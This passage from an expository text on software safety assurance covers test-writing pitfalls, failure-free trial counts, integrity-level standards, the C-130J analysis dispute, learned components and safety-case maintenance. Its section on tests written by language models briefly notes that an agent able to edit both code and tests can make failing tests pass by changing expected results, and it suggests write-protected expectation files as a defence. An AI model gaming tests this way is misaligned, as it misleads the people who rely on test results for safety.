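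Yuan and colleagues also found that a unit test could reproduce 77% of all the failures. But ordinary unit testing might not have found them, because most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order. In one case, a file system failed to make a second copy of some data only when a user uploaded a file and then added to it before a second storage machine started. A tester who didn't already know this sequence would have to pick it out from a huge number of others.

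### Tests written by language models

Language models can write hundreds of unit tests in minutes, so high coverage takes little effort. The main danger is that a model may derive the expected results from the code it is supposed to check. People make the same mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues quote aviation guidance on the natural tendency, when writing tests from the code, to treat the code's actual output as the expected result. They add that such tests cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement.

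Suppose the pump's software converts pounds to kilograms by multiplying by 2.2 when it should divide. A model that sees only this code may write a test in which 110 pounds become 242 kilograms. The test passes and covers every statement, and the patient gets almost five times the right dose. A model that starts from the requirement would write a test that checks for 50 kilograms, and that test would fail. The team has to investigate that failure. If its testing tool automatically discards generated tests that fail, it will discard the only test that found the mistake.

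Mutation testing does not solve this problem. If someone changes 2.2 to 2.3 in the code, the test that expects 242 kilograms fails, so it counts as detecting the planted fault. A set of tests can therefore detect every planted fault while repeating the programmer's misunderstanding. Somebody has to compare the expected results with the requirement, at least for the functions that safety depends on.

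Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests helps when the requirement is clear, but the model may misread an unclear requirement just as the programmer did. An agent allowed to edit both the code and the tests can make a failing test pass by changing the expected result. To prevent this, developers can keep the expected results in separate files, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with specifications, and deny the agent permission to change those files.

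Tests that only record what the code does now can still detect later changes. If a change alters the dose for a 70-kilogram patient, they will fail. A pass supports the claim that the behaviour has not changed, which is useful only if other evidence shows that the original behaviour was right.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

A statistical test supports a claim about how often a system fails, such as the claim that an emergency shutdown function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers simulate demands like those expected in service and count the failures. If the function fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the others, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

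Engineers want a bad function to have little chance of passing the whole test. For a confidence level *c*, they choose *n* so that a function exactly at the limit passes with a probability of at most 1 − *c*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *c*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

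For 95% confidence and a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so the function has to pass 2,995 trials without a failure. A handy approximation for 95% confidence is 3/*p*. The table gives the number of trials for the upper limit of each safety integrity level:

| Claim: fails on fewer than | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 demands (SIL 1) | 29 | 44 |
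| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At one minute per simulated demand, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours and 29,956 take about three weeks, which is feasible for many companies. But the product has to be more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. Even a function that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

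The 95% confidence level means that a function that fails on at least 1 in 1,000 demands would have passed this test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this function meets the claim also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%. Failure-free trials can also strengthen the belief that a program contains no faults, but that is a different claim from saying that its failure rate is low.

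The formula is valid only under certain conditions, and each of them needs evidence in the safety argument:

- The trials resemble real demands in kind and frequency. Engineers might check this against records from similar plants.
- The trials are independent. Repeating one simulated demand 2,995 times on a program that always responds in the same way amounts to one trial.
- The person or program that judges the results, which engineers call an oracle, notices failures. If an automatic oracle notices only 80% of them, the test needs about 3,740 trials instead of 2,995.
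- Nobody changes the program during the test. Bertolino and Strigini explain that testing restarts from scratch after a repair, because nobody can be sure that a particular repair made the program more reliable.

A team may be tempted to break the last condition. If the function fails on trial 2,900 and a programmer corrects the fault, the corrected program has no failure-free trials yet, so running another 95 does not complete the test.

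### The limits for very low failure rates

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. For a system that works continuously, the chance of no failure in *T* hours at a failure rate λ is e^(−λ*T*). If λ is one in a billion per hour, this chance falls to 5% after about 3 billion hours, so reaching that level would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

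Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to fix bugs as they appear, track the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug had been removed and on less than 0.1% after six. Butler and Finelli assumed that such trends would continue and calculated how long it would take to reach a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Just finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

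Testers can also run the tests faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day could reach the same target in just over a year if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so their tests can run barely faster than real time, and slower systems usually need longer to process each input. Someone also has to check whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates below about one in 10 million hours for life-critical real-time software.

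Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, who has seen it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. An observer who wants to claim more needs strong evidence from other sources.

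Debugging becomes less and less productive because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in one military command system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

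In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and still considered its main message valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and the oracle reliable. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most one in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for the earlier Sizewell B reactor.

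They also made clear that they had set no fixed limit on credible claims, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had often credited them with one. What engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. A protection program with a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network. They also objected to people citing their work to defend certifying aircraft software without a failure rate. In their view, a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate is a reason for limited confidence in the system.

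### What changes for a learned component

Trained models are harder to unit test because testers have to derive their cases from labelled examples instead of a complete specification. For a runway detector, each label gives the expected result for one picture but does not show where the difficult boundary lies. Labels can also be wrong. If labellers gave the wrong answer for 1 in 200 test pictures, a measured error rate of 1 in 1,000 means little until somebody has checked the labels.

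Testers learn almost nothing from measuring a neural network's code coverage. A typical image-recognition network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture can run every statement in the code. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) likewise conclude that the source code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests in ISO 26262 don't apply to deep neural networks.

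Statistical tests remain possible, but test items are often correlated. Suppose engineers test a runway detector on 3,000 pictures, 100 from each of 30 landings, and it makes no mistakes. The formula seems to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000. But pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. A common correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pictures per landing and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 pictures count as about 59 independent ones, which support a claim of only about 1 error in 20. Adding pictures from new landings would help far more than adding pictures from the same 30.

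The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. Suppose the detector misses 1 runway in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. With fog in 10% of the test pictures, the overall rate is about 1 in 900. At an airport with fog on 40% of landings, it is about 1 in 250. Engineers can recalculate the rate for a new mix if they measured each condition separately, but not for a condition missing from the test, such as a new camera. Tests of conventional software have this weakness too. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. This weakness matters even more when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a language model's failure rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it will respond to someone trying to make it fail.

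Because retraining is easy, a team can test many models and release one that passed by luck. A model that errs on exactly 1 in 1,000 inputs has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 independent trials without an error. If a team tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming that their results are independent. The team should choose a model on one set of data and then test it once on fresh data.

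Several kinds of test remain meaningful for a system with a learned component:

- Unit tests of the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that resizes pictures or switches to a fallback.
- Tests of the fallback itself. Engineers can feed in a low confidence score and measure whether the car starts to slow down in time, without knowing how the model calculates its scores.
- Tests of known relations. Nobody needs a complete definition of a runway to require that a slightly darker copy of a picture gets the same answer.
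- Repeat tests of inputs that caused earlier failures, which can show whether those failures have returned after retraining.
- Statistical tests on fresh, independent examples, with a separate result for each important condition.

The number of independent examples limits what statistical tests can support. If a stop-sign detector passes 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, the result supports a claim that it misses at most about 1 sign in 1,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take about 3 million encounters without a miss, and another 3 million after each retraining. Developers who need a rate that low usually have to rely partly on a separate safeguard, such as a monitor.

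## What following a prescribed process shows

When a failure rate is too low to test for, developers can support their claim by following a standard that prescribes how the work is done, with stricter rules for riskier functions. They show an assessor plans, reviews and test records instead of a measured rate. Engineers have argued for decades about how much such records prove.

### How an integrity level selects the work

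Engineers first grade the risk. Under IEC 61508, the grade depends on how rarely the function may fail, as in the example of the tank that could burst. ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, which is the strictest. Engineers choose one by judging how badly a failure could hurt people, how often cars are in situations where it could, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The aviation guideline DO-178C has levels from A, the strictest, to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

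The grade then determines how strongly IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 recommend each technique in their tables. For example, both standards highly recommend MC/DC, the strictest of the coverage measures described above, only at their top levels, SIL 4 and ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, from coding guidelines to integration tests.

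DO-178C sets objectives rather than prescribing techniques. The software level determines which objectives the developer has to meet and how many of them must be checked by someone who did not do the work. In CrossTalk (2003), a US journal on defence software, Budden lists the documents that developers need at each level of the previous edition, DO-178B. The table combines his list with the coverage rules.

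| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the developer adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| E | None on the aircraft's capability or the pilots' workload | Nothing |
| D | Minor | Plans, requirements, a design description, tests with recorded results, problem reports and independent quality assurance |
| C | Major | Written standards for requirements, design and code; more detailed plans; statement coverage |
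| B | Hazardous | Branch coverage; more rigorous quality assurance records |
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC; more rigorous tests, with more independence from the programmers |

Developers also have to document the links from each requirement to a part of the design and to a test, which engineers call traceability. If a requirement changes later, the links show which tests to repeat.

A level applies to a particular use of the software. Budden warns buyers of ready-made components that approval in one aircraft does not carry over to the next. The use can also change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, pilots may start to rely on a moving map that the manufacturer added as a convenience, and the map's level is then too low for that use.

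### From a strict process to safe software

Salay and Czarnecki put the principle behind ISO 26262 in one sentence: developing software with enough rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. For a critical function with a target failure rate, the inference runs as follows:

1. A failure could kill many people, so the function may fail dangerously at most once in a billion hours.
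2. This target puts the software at the strictest level.
3. The developer carried out every activity for that level, and an assessor confirmed it.
4. Therefore, the software fails dangerously at most once in a billion hours.

Habli and colleagues identify a "large inductive gap" between steps 3 and 4. Step 1 limits how often something may happen, while step 3 gives people a reason to be confident, which depends on how much they know. To connect the two, the developer has to justify the claim that what remains unknown about the software is small enough for the required failure rate. Carrying out the listed activities does not provide that justification.

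According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of between one in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 hours. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, which is 100,000 to a million times lower, the safety argument has to rely on confidence in the process to make up the difference.

The standards treat step 4 differently. IEC lets a developer claim the target figure after meeting all the requirements. DO-178B states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that engineers cannot use such a rate in the aircraft's safety assessment. It is therefore a mistake to enter "one in a billion" for a program merely because it is level A.

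A bolt manufacturer can test a sample, learn how good its process is, and predict the quality of the bolts it did not test. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that this inference fails for software because developers rarely make the same product twice. A better process can lead to better software, but the council finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability.

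Even a perfect history would be weak evidence that the next program will meet its target. Suppose a company has followed the strictest level for 20 programs and knows that all 20 met their targets. If the next program were a random draw from the same kind of work, the formula for failure-free trials would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such programs miss their target.

Habli and colleagues quote two other writers who have questioned whether stricter levels lead to lower failure rates. Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each level in IEC 61508 result from value judgements. McDermid concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

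Process records do support a more modest claim, that the results of the work are trustworthy. Suppose the developer of the infusion pump can show that someone other than the programmer wrote the tests, and that the hospital uses the version that was tested. A reader then has good reason to believe the test report, but the report may contain no test of an overdose. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to write a separate argument about the product, which starts from each safety requirement and explains why the evidence for it is strong enough.

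### The case against relying on compliance

Daniel Jackson of MIT chaired the National Research Council's study. The committee found that evidence for the benefits of certification was hard to find and that experience varied greatly between industries. It was most critical of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products.

Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on having Windows 2000 evaluated at the fourth of the scheme's seven levels, the highest level usually sought for commercial products. For the next version, Windows Server 2003, its engineers analysed likely attacks and ran static analysis tools during development. According to the National Research Council, that version had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities before anyone had evaluated it. The comparison comes from Microsoft, and the two versions differ in many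 other ways. But it is consistent with how evaluators worked, because they concentrated on documents and security features, while attackers look for mistakes anywhere in the code.

Jackson later took a stricter position in *5 criteria for credibility* (2013), his slides for a conference on software certification. He describes statements such as "S was built using IEC61508" as arguments by delegation, which have "minimal credibility". He accepts them from consumers but not from producers. A hospital that buys a pump cannot redo the manufacturer's analysis, but the manufacturer should know why its own pump is safe. Jackson also puts full branch coverage in this category. That goes too far if the test results are included, since they are evidence about the product itself.

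Wassyng and colleagues want software certified the way baby walkers are, and find it strange that regulators test a walker directly but evaluate a pacemaker through its manufacturer's documents. They imagine a walker treated like a pacemaker. The manufacturer would submit its requirements, design reviews, list of materials and test plan, and the regulator would evaluate these instead of, for example, measuring the force needed to tip over a walker that has hit an obstacle.

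The baby walker example used by Wassyng and colleagues also shows the limits of product tests. The early tipping tests could not show whether a walker would fall down stairs, so regulators added dynamic tests. Canada eventually banned all baby walkers, including those that met the standard. Wassyng and colleagues recognize that product standards do not solve every problem, and for software they prefer evidence that includes mathematical verification as well as tests.

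In the best-known description of the reasoning behind integrity levels, Rushby says that developers who cannot demonstrate how well they have done will "show how hard we've tried", and will try harder on critical components. He sees little evidence about which activities work, or that doing more of them is better. He was a member of Jackson's committee, so the two criticisms are not independent.

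One of his examples shows how a developer can meet a requirement and defeat its purpose. An autopilot has two units. The active unit applies complex rules to decide when to enter roll mode, while the standby unit copies the active one. An automatic test generator, set to produce a test in which a unit enters roll mode, takes the shortest route by putting the unit on standby and having it copy the other. The MC/DC requirement assumes that whoever writes the tests is trying to find errors, but tests like this can achieve full MC/DC and still be very poor at finding them.

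Rushby also objects to accepting weaker evidence for less critical software. He would rather the developer claim less and deal with the resulting hazards elsewhere in the design. For instance, if a company can't afford strong evidence that a controller never commands too high a speed, it can drop that claim and fit a mechanical speed limiter.

### The case for standards

Standards have advantages that some of their critics acknowledge. Rushby thinks prescribed processes work well in fields that change slowly, because each edition of a standard can pass on what engineers learned from the last. A team that writes its own safety argument may overlook lessons from past mistakes that a standard contains. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticizes people who rely on an argument and ignore this body of knowledge, as well as people who think compliance is enough.

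A prescribed process is also predictable. A developer who knows the required documents in advance can plan the work, and an assessor can see at once if something is missing. This advantage depends on detailed rules. According to the National Research Council, DO-178B was so imprecise at first that different evaluators reached very different results, and the authorities had to add guidance and training to make evaluations more consistent. Even so, 76% of respondents in a survey that the council cites acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities.

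Developers can also get predictability by asking the regulator to comment on their planned evidence in advance. Wassyng and colleagues describe the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, the first of its kind in Canada. In 1988, regulators were struggling to decide whether to license it. The owner eventually delivered more than 20 large binders of correctness proofs. The regulator granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the redesign, the owner sought the regulator's comments in advance, and licensing went smoothly. The regulator concentrated on the evidence, although it also wanted to understand the process.

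Standards also take less expertise to follow. The National Research Council admits that its own approach, in which developers make explicit claims and choose the evidence for them, would probably require skills that are in short supply. A small manufacturer without an experienced safety engineer may do better with a list of prescribed steps than by choosing its own claims and evidence.

The strongest point in favour of DO-178B is aviation's safety record. The council calls aviation software's record excellent, with remarkably few failures, and reports that many in the industry credit the guideline. It also suggests that culture may matter more than the particular activities, because engineers who know that many lives depend on their code tend to work cautiously and welcome criticism. No one has tested the two explanations separately, and both may be true, since a demanding standard can help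 create a careful culture. Rushby worries about relying on culture because he thinks current business models are eroding it. He thinks a certification scheme should work because of what it explicitly requires.

Near misses also make the record harder to interpret. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine, and a second engine faltered. The crew found they were critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send its data to the rest of the aircraft, but the software chose one that could not send any data. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

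Safety arguments, the alternative to compliance, do not have much better evidence behind them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified them with theory and with plausible, common-sense reasons. These are grounds for expecting the approach to work, but they don't measure how well it has worked.

### The C-130J evidence

Critics of compliance have often cited one set of measurements from static analysis of aircraft software. In the 1990s, the British Ministry of Defence had a military aircraft's software checked this way. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence company, reported on this kind of work in CrossTalk. The systems he covers include flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes, and range from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code.

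German counts the "anomalies" in each thousand lines of code. The worst program, written in C, had 500, or one for every two lines. Programs in Ada, a language designed for reliability, had 25 on average. Code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that tools can analyse more fully, had 4. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. He estimates that an average military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. At the Ada average, that much code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them relevant to safety.

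He also compares software at the two strictest levels of DO-178B and reports "no discernible difference" between them. Level A requires MC/DC and level B does not, so the result suggests the extra testing achieved nothing. The National Research Council took the same finding from an earlier paper, German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001). The Council described the software as certified and concluded that MC/DC, at least as carried out on these systems, did not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects.

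Dewi Daniels disputes this. He helped carry out the analysis as leader of one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, and later spent six months at Lockheed writing part of the aircraft's safety case. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, identifies the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, and states that the analysis often took place before testing was complete. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, attributes this to time pressure and says that the data therefore do not show how well DO-178B verification works. In a longer message that Driscoll (2019) quoted in the same online discussion, Daniels adds that most of the analysed software had not yet been through that verification.

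The word "anomaly" is also too broad. Daniels recalls about seven categories, from a defect that could cause a catastrophe to a spelling mistake in a document. The most alarming number in the article comes from the worst program, which he analysed. Its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the code. The process kept this program out of the aircraft, because the engineer who reviewed it for certification rejected it and Lockheed bought a replacement from another supplier.

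If Daniels is right, the lack of difference between levels A and B is not surprising, because the two levels differ mainly in how thoroughly developers test, and they had not finished testing much of this code. Martyn Thomas, a member of Jackson's committee, had cited the analysis in the 2019 discussion as evidence that MC/DC can leave many defects undetected. After reading Daniels's reply, he wrote that the article had "certainly misled" him and seemed grossly misleading if the data were that poor.

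Daniels wrote from memory about two decades later, and his accounts vary from "many cases" to a majority of the software. He tried to contact German but got no response. However, he had first-hand knowledge of the timing, and German's article does not say how far along each program was when the analysts examined it. The C-130J case therefore does not show whether MC/DC or stricter levels help.

Even with finished code, the comparison could not have shown what following a strict process achieves, because both groups followed one. The programs also differed in purpose, language and supplier. A better study would compare finished programs of similar size and purpose across all the levels, and count only defects that could affect safety.

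Daniels accepts the results on programming languages, with reservations. The SPARK program had far fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also specified it mathematically and proved the code against the specification. Suppliers varied so much that the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program.

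### Two approaches to a wheel-braking system

A prescribed process and a safety argument can use much the same evidence but show different things. Software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes is an example. One requirement is that the brakes stay off until the wheels are turning, because a tyre can burst if its wheel is locked when it touches the runway.

Suppose an aircraft's software must keep the brakes off while the wheels are still and allow braking once they turn. A team following DO-178C turns this requirement into a design and code. Testers check that the software meets the requirement and measure test coverage. An independent reviewer traces the requirement to the code and the tests, and the software passes all of these checks.

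A second team starts from the hazard that the aircraft runs off the end of the runway because its brakes do not work. It claims that the software allows braking whenever the aircraft has landed. The same tests, coverage figures and reviews support this claim, but only on the assumption that the wheels always turn after landing. Once the team writes down this assumption, a pilot who reads it may point out that tyres can slide over a flooded runway without turning.

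An Airbus A320 had a fatal crash while landing in Warsaw in 1993. Its wheels skidded on the wet runway instead of turning, so the software did not detect the landing and prevented the pilot from slowing down. Jackson uses the accident to show that an argument can be logical and still be wrong, because wheel rotation was an unreliable sign that the aircraft was on the ground.

The second team started with a hazard analysis of the software, which DO-178C does not require. Under DO-178C, the software's level and safety requirements come from a safety assessment of the larger system, which other engineers carry out under separate guidance. If programmers add requirements, they have to report them to those engineers. But if the assessment overlooked flooded runways, the software team can meet every objective without discovering the mistake.

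Five criteria help in choosing between the approaches:

- **Link to the hazard.** The safety argument does better because it states why each test matters for stopping the aircraft.
- **Predictability.** The standard does better, since the team knows before it starts which records the assessor will want.
- **Ease of review.** An assessor can check more quickly that a set of DO-178C records is complete, but can judge more easily from an argument whether the evidence is relevant.
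- **Skill required.** The standard asks less of the team. Someone has to think of the flooded runway for the argument to be any better, and an inexperienced team may simply write that the wheels turn.
- **New technology.** The argument adapts more easily. If the manufacturer replaces the wheel sensors with a camera and a trained model, the claim about braking stays the same, while many of the prescribed activities no longer fit.

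A developer can follow a prescribed process and also state the safety argument behind it. In *Explicate '78* (2015), NASA's Michael Holloway treats DO-178C as containing a safety argument that nobody had stated, and he has worked on writing it out. With that argument in writing, the braking team could see which of the argument's claims depend on the system's safety assessment and ask the assessors about wet runways.

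### How much of ISO 26262 still applies to machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki measured how poorly the prescribed methods fit trained models. They took into account that there may be no complete specification and that people may be unable to interpret the trained model. Reviewers of the runway detector face the same two obstacles.

For each ASIL, they gave a method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it recommends it. They then divided the total weight of the methods that still apply by the total weight of all the methods. For example, a level with two highly recommended methods and two recommended ones has a total weight of 6. If one of each still applies, the score is 3/6, or 50%. The table gives the average score over the four levels.

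| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector built as a deep neural network has both problems. A method remains useful only if neither problem rules it out, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, can still apply.

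The scores cover only about half of the 83 methods. Most of the unscored methods concern coding, design and fault tolerance. Methods for detecting an error and switching to a fallback can still help, because they operate outside the model and don't require inspecting its internals.

Even the 97% for testing may be too high. Code-coverage measures have so much weight in the standard that Salay and Czarnecki could not have reached that score without counting at least some of them as applicable. But as described earlier, full code coverage shows almost nothing about a neural network.

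Their own proposals include requirements for collecting and checking datasets. They also propose partial specifications, which could contain known relations like the earlier one about darker pictures.

Standards have since filled some of the gaps. ISO 21448, which was still in development in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a system performs poorly without malfunctioning, as in the hands-off steering example. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft dealt with such performance limits mainly through hazard analysis and vehicle tests, without requirements for software development like those in ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 now covers development measures for trained models. Developers must argue that their measures are effective, so completing a checklist is not enough.

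## Maintenance and change: keeping the argument true after release

Engineers usually write a safety argument before the product enters service, so it rests partly on predictions about how parts will wear, how people will use the product and whether technicians will maintain it. After release, those predictions can turn out wrong and engineers may change the product, so someone has to keep checking that the argument still describes the product in use.

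### A failure probability that depends on inspection

Some figures that look like properties of a design depend on maintenance. For example, a valve that shuts off the fuel to a furnace in an emergency normally stays open, so if it sticks, nobody notices until an inspector tries to close it or an emergency occurs.

Suppose the valve sticks at a rate of *r* per hour, and an inspector tests it every *T* hours and repairs it if necessary. At *t* hours after an inspection, the probability that the valve has stuck is about *rt*, provided this number is small. It rises steadily from 0 to *rT* before the next inspection, so on average:

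probability of failure on demand ≈ *rT*/2

For a valve with one failure per million hours and an inspection every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. If inspections slip to every three years, the probability rises to 0.013 and the valve drops to SIL 1. The valve leaves the SIL 2 band once the interval exceeds 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months.

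The formula assumes that an inspection finds every failure. An inspector who closes the valve only halfway can't tell whether it seals. Suppose 10% of failures are of a kind the inspection misses, and the plant replaces its valves after 20 years. For those failures, *T* is 20 years:

0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.013

A poor yearly inspection can therefore do as much harm as skipping two inspections out of three. The interval matters even more for redundant valves. If two valves fail independently and an inspector tests both on the same day, the average probability that both have stuck is (*rT*)²/3, so tripling the interval multiplies that probability by nine.

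To support the figure of 0.0044, engineers need evidence for the failure rate, a test procedure that detects the relevant failures, and records showing that inspections happen on time. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, quote a principle from British nuclear regulation that any inspection frequency claimed in a safety case belongs in the maintenance schedule. A manager who wants to postpone an inspection can then see that the delay would affect the safety argument as well as the budget.

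### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid give several ways, besides late inspections, for an argument to go out of date. Regulators may add a requirement after an accident, as they did after a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft. An owner may want to run a plant for longer than planned, as happened with Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors. Operators may change their habits. If a warning buzzer in a train cab sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, although the argument depends on them responding to it.

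Kelly and McDermid propose a five-step method, based on Goal Structuring Notation, for dealing with such changes. They illustrate it with software that must shut down a nuclear reactor within 5 seconds. The evidence that it meets this limit comes from an analysis of the code, which put the worst-case response time at 2.7 seconds, and from tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. After the regulator has accepted the argument, engineers learn that the analysis tool had a flaw.

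1. **Recognize the challenge.** The flaw casts doubt on the tool's results.
2. **Locate it in the argument.** The engineers look for the affected requirements, evidence and assumptions. Here, it is one item of evidence, the timing analysis.
3. **Trace its effects.** They follow the arrows upwards from that item. The analysis supports the figure of 2.7 seconds, which supports the claim of less than 5 seconds. The tests still support that claim too.
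4. **Choose a repair.** The engineers could accept a weaker argument, find different evidence or run the analysis again on a corrected tool. They choose to run it again, and check whether this affects anything else. The analysis assumes certain times for the processor's instructions, and that assumption must still hold.
5. **Repair the argument from the top down.** The 5-second claim stands. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineers restate the lower claim and replace the reference to the old results.

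The large margin below 5 seconds helps because a somewhat slower worst case does not affect the main claim. Kelly and McDermid compare such margins to a car's crumple zone. They also recommend supporting important claims with independent kinds of evidence. But the tests can't fully replace the analysis in this example, since the slowest run in the tests may not be the slowest possible.

A changed assumption can affect more of the argument than a changed test result. If an airline starts flying an aircraft outside the operating limits assumed in its safety argument, engineers have to reconsider every claim that depends on those limits. The tracing rules deliberately mark everything that might be affected. An engineer then decides which items are actually affected, and should record the reason for each "no impact" decision so that others can check it.

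The diagram does not show every dependency. For example, engineers may use a table of component failures to calculate the probability of an accident, but not draw an arrow between the two documents. If someone later corrects the table, the argument may still contain the old result.

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, suggest attaching to each item of evidence a list of its inputs and their versions, so that a program can flag any item that relies on an outdated input. In their example, the software in a truck's fuel monitor has five threads, or parts that take turns running. An engineer moves the work of one thread into another and labels the new architecture version 1.1. The program then flags an analysis showing that the software can't get stuck in a loop. Someone has to repeat that analysis because it used the older architecture.

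Jaradat and Graydon had not yet implemented the method or measured its benefits. The method also depends on complete lists. In the reactor example, the timing analysis would trigger no warning if its list included only the code, because the code had not changed. Engineers should therefore list the tools they used too, which would also help them find every other result the flawed tool had produced.

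### Why a fix can invalidate earlier tests

A design change that removes one hazard can weaken the evidence about others. A test result describes the tested version, so engineers need a reason to believe it still applies to the next version.

Suppose the manufacturer of the infusion pump adds a limit on the rates that nurses can type. Unit tests of the dose routine may still be valid if the routine, its inputs and the compiler are unchanged. But earlier trials with nurses used a keypad that accepted every rate, so they can't show how nurses respond when the pump rejects one. Any count of failure-free trials of the whole pump starts again from zero, as it does after a repair.

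Engineers can keep more of their old evidence if they show that a change has only local effects. They might compare the old and new compiled programs, check which data the new code can alter and confirm that it doesn't delay anything else.

Retraining a model usually affects much more of the argument than a code fix does. It can alter every weight, so engineers can't tell by inspection which behaviour will stay the same. For example, adding daytime pictures to the training data might make a model worse at night. The table compares two changes to the car with hands-off steering, and assumes that the code fix doesn't change the model or its inputs.

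| Evidence | After a fix to the code that alerts the driver | After retraining the model that recognizes the road |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of the alert code | Repeat | Keep |
| Review of the training data | Keep | Review new and relabelled pictures, and the balance of the whole set |
| Error rates in rain, fog and darkness | Keep | Measure again in every condition, on fresh data |
| Choice of 0.80 as the confidence threshold | Keep | Check again, since the new model may be more confident when it is wrong |
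| Time from a low confidence score to slowing down | Repeat | Repeat if the new model may take longer to run |
| Joint test of the model and the fallback | Repeat | Repeat |

Sometimes the model stays the same but its surroundings change. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a partly automated way to trace the effects of such changes. The method starts with a change in the range of inputs the model may encounter, identifies the affected datasets, performance requirements and parts of the safety argument, and recommends what safety engineers should do about them. The researchers built it into an engineering tool called FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

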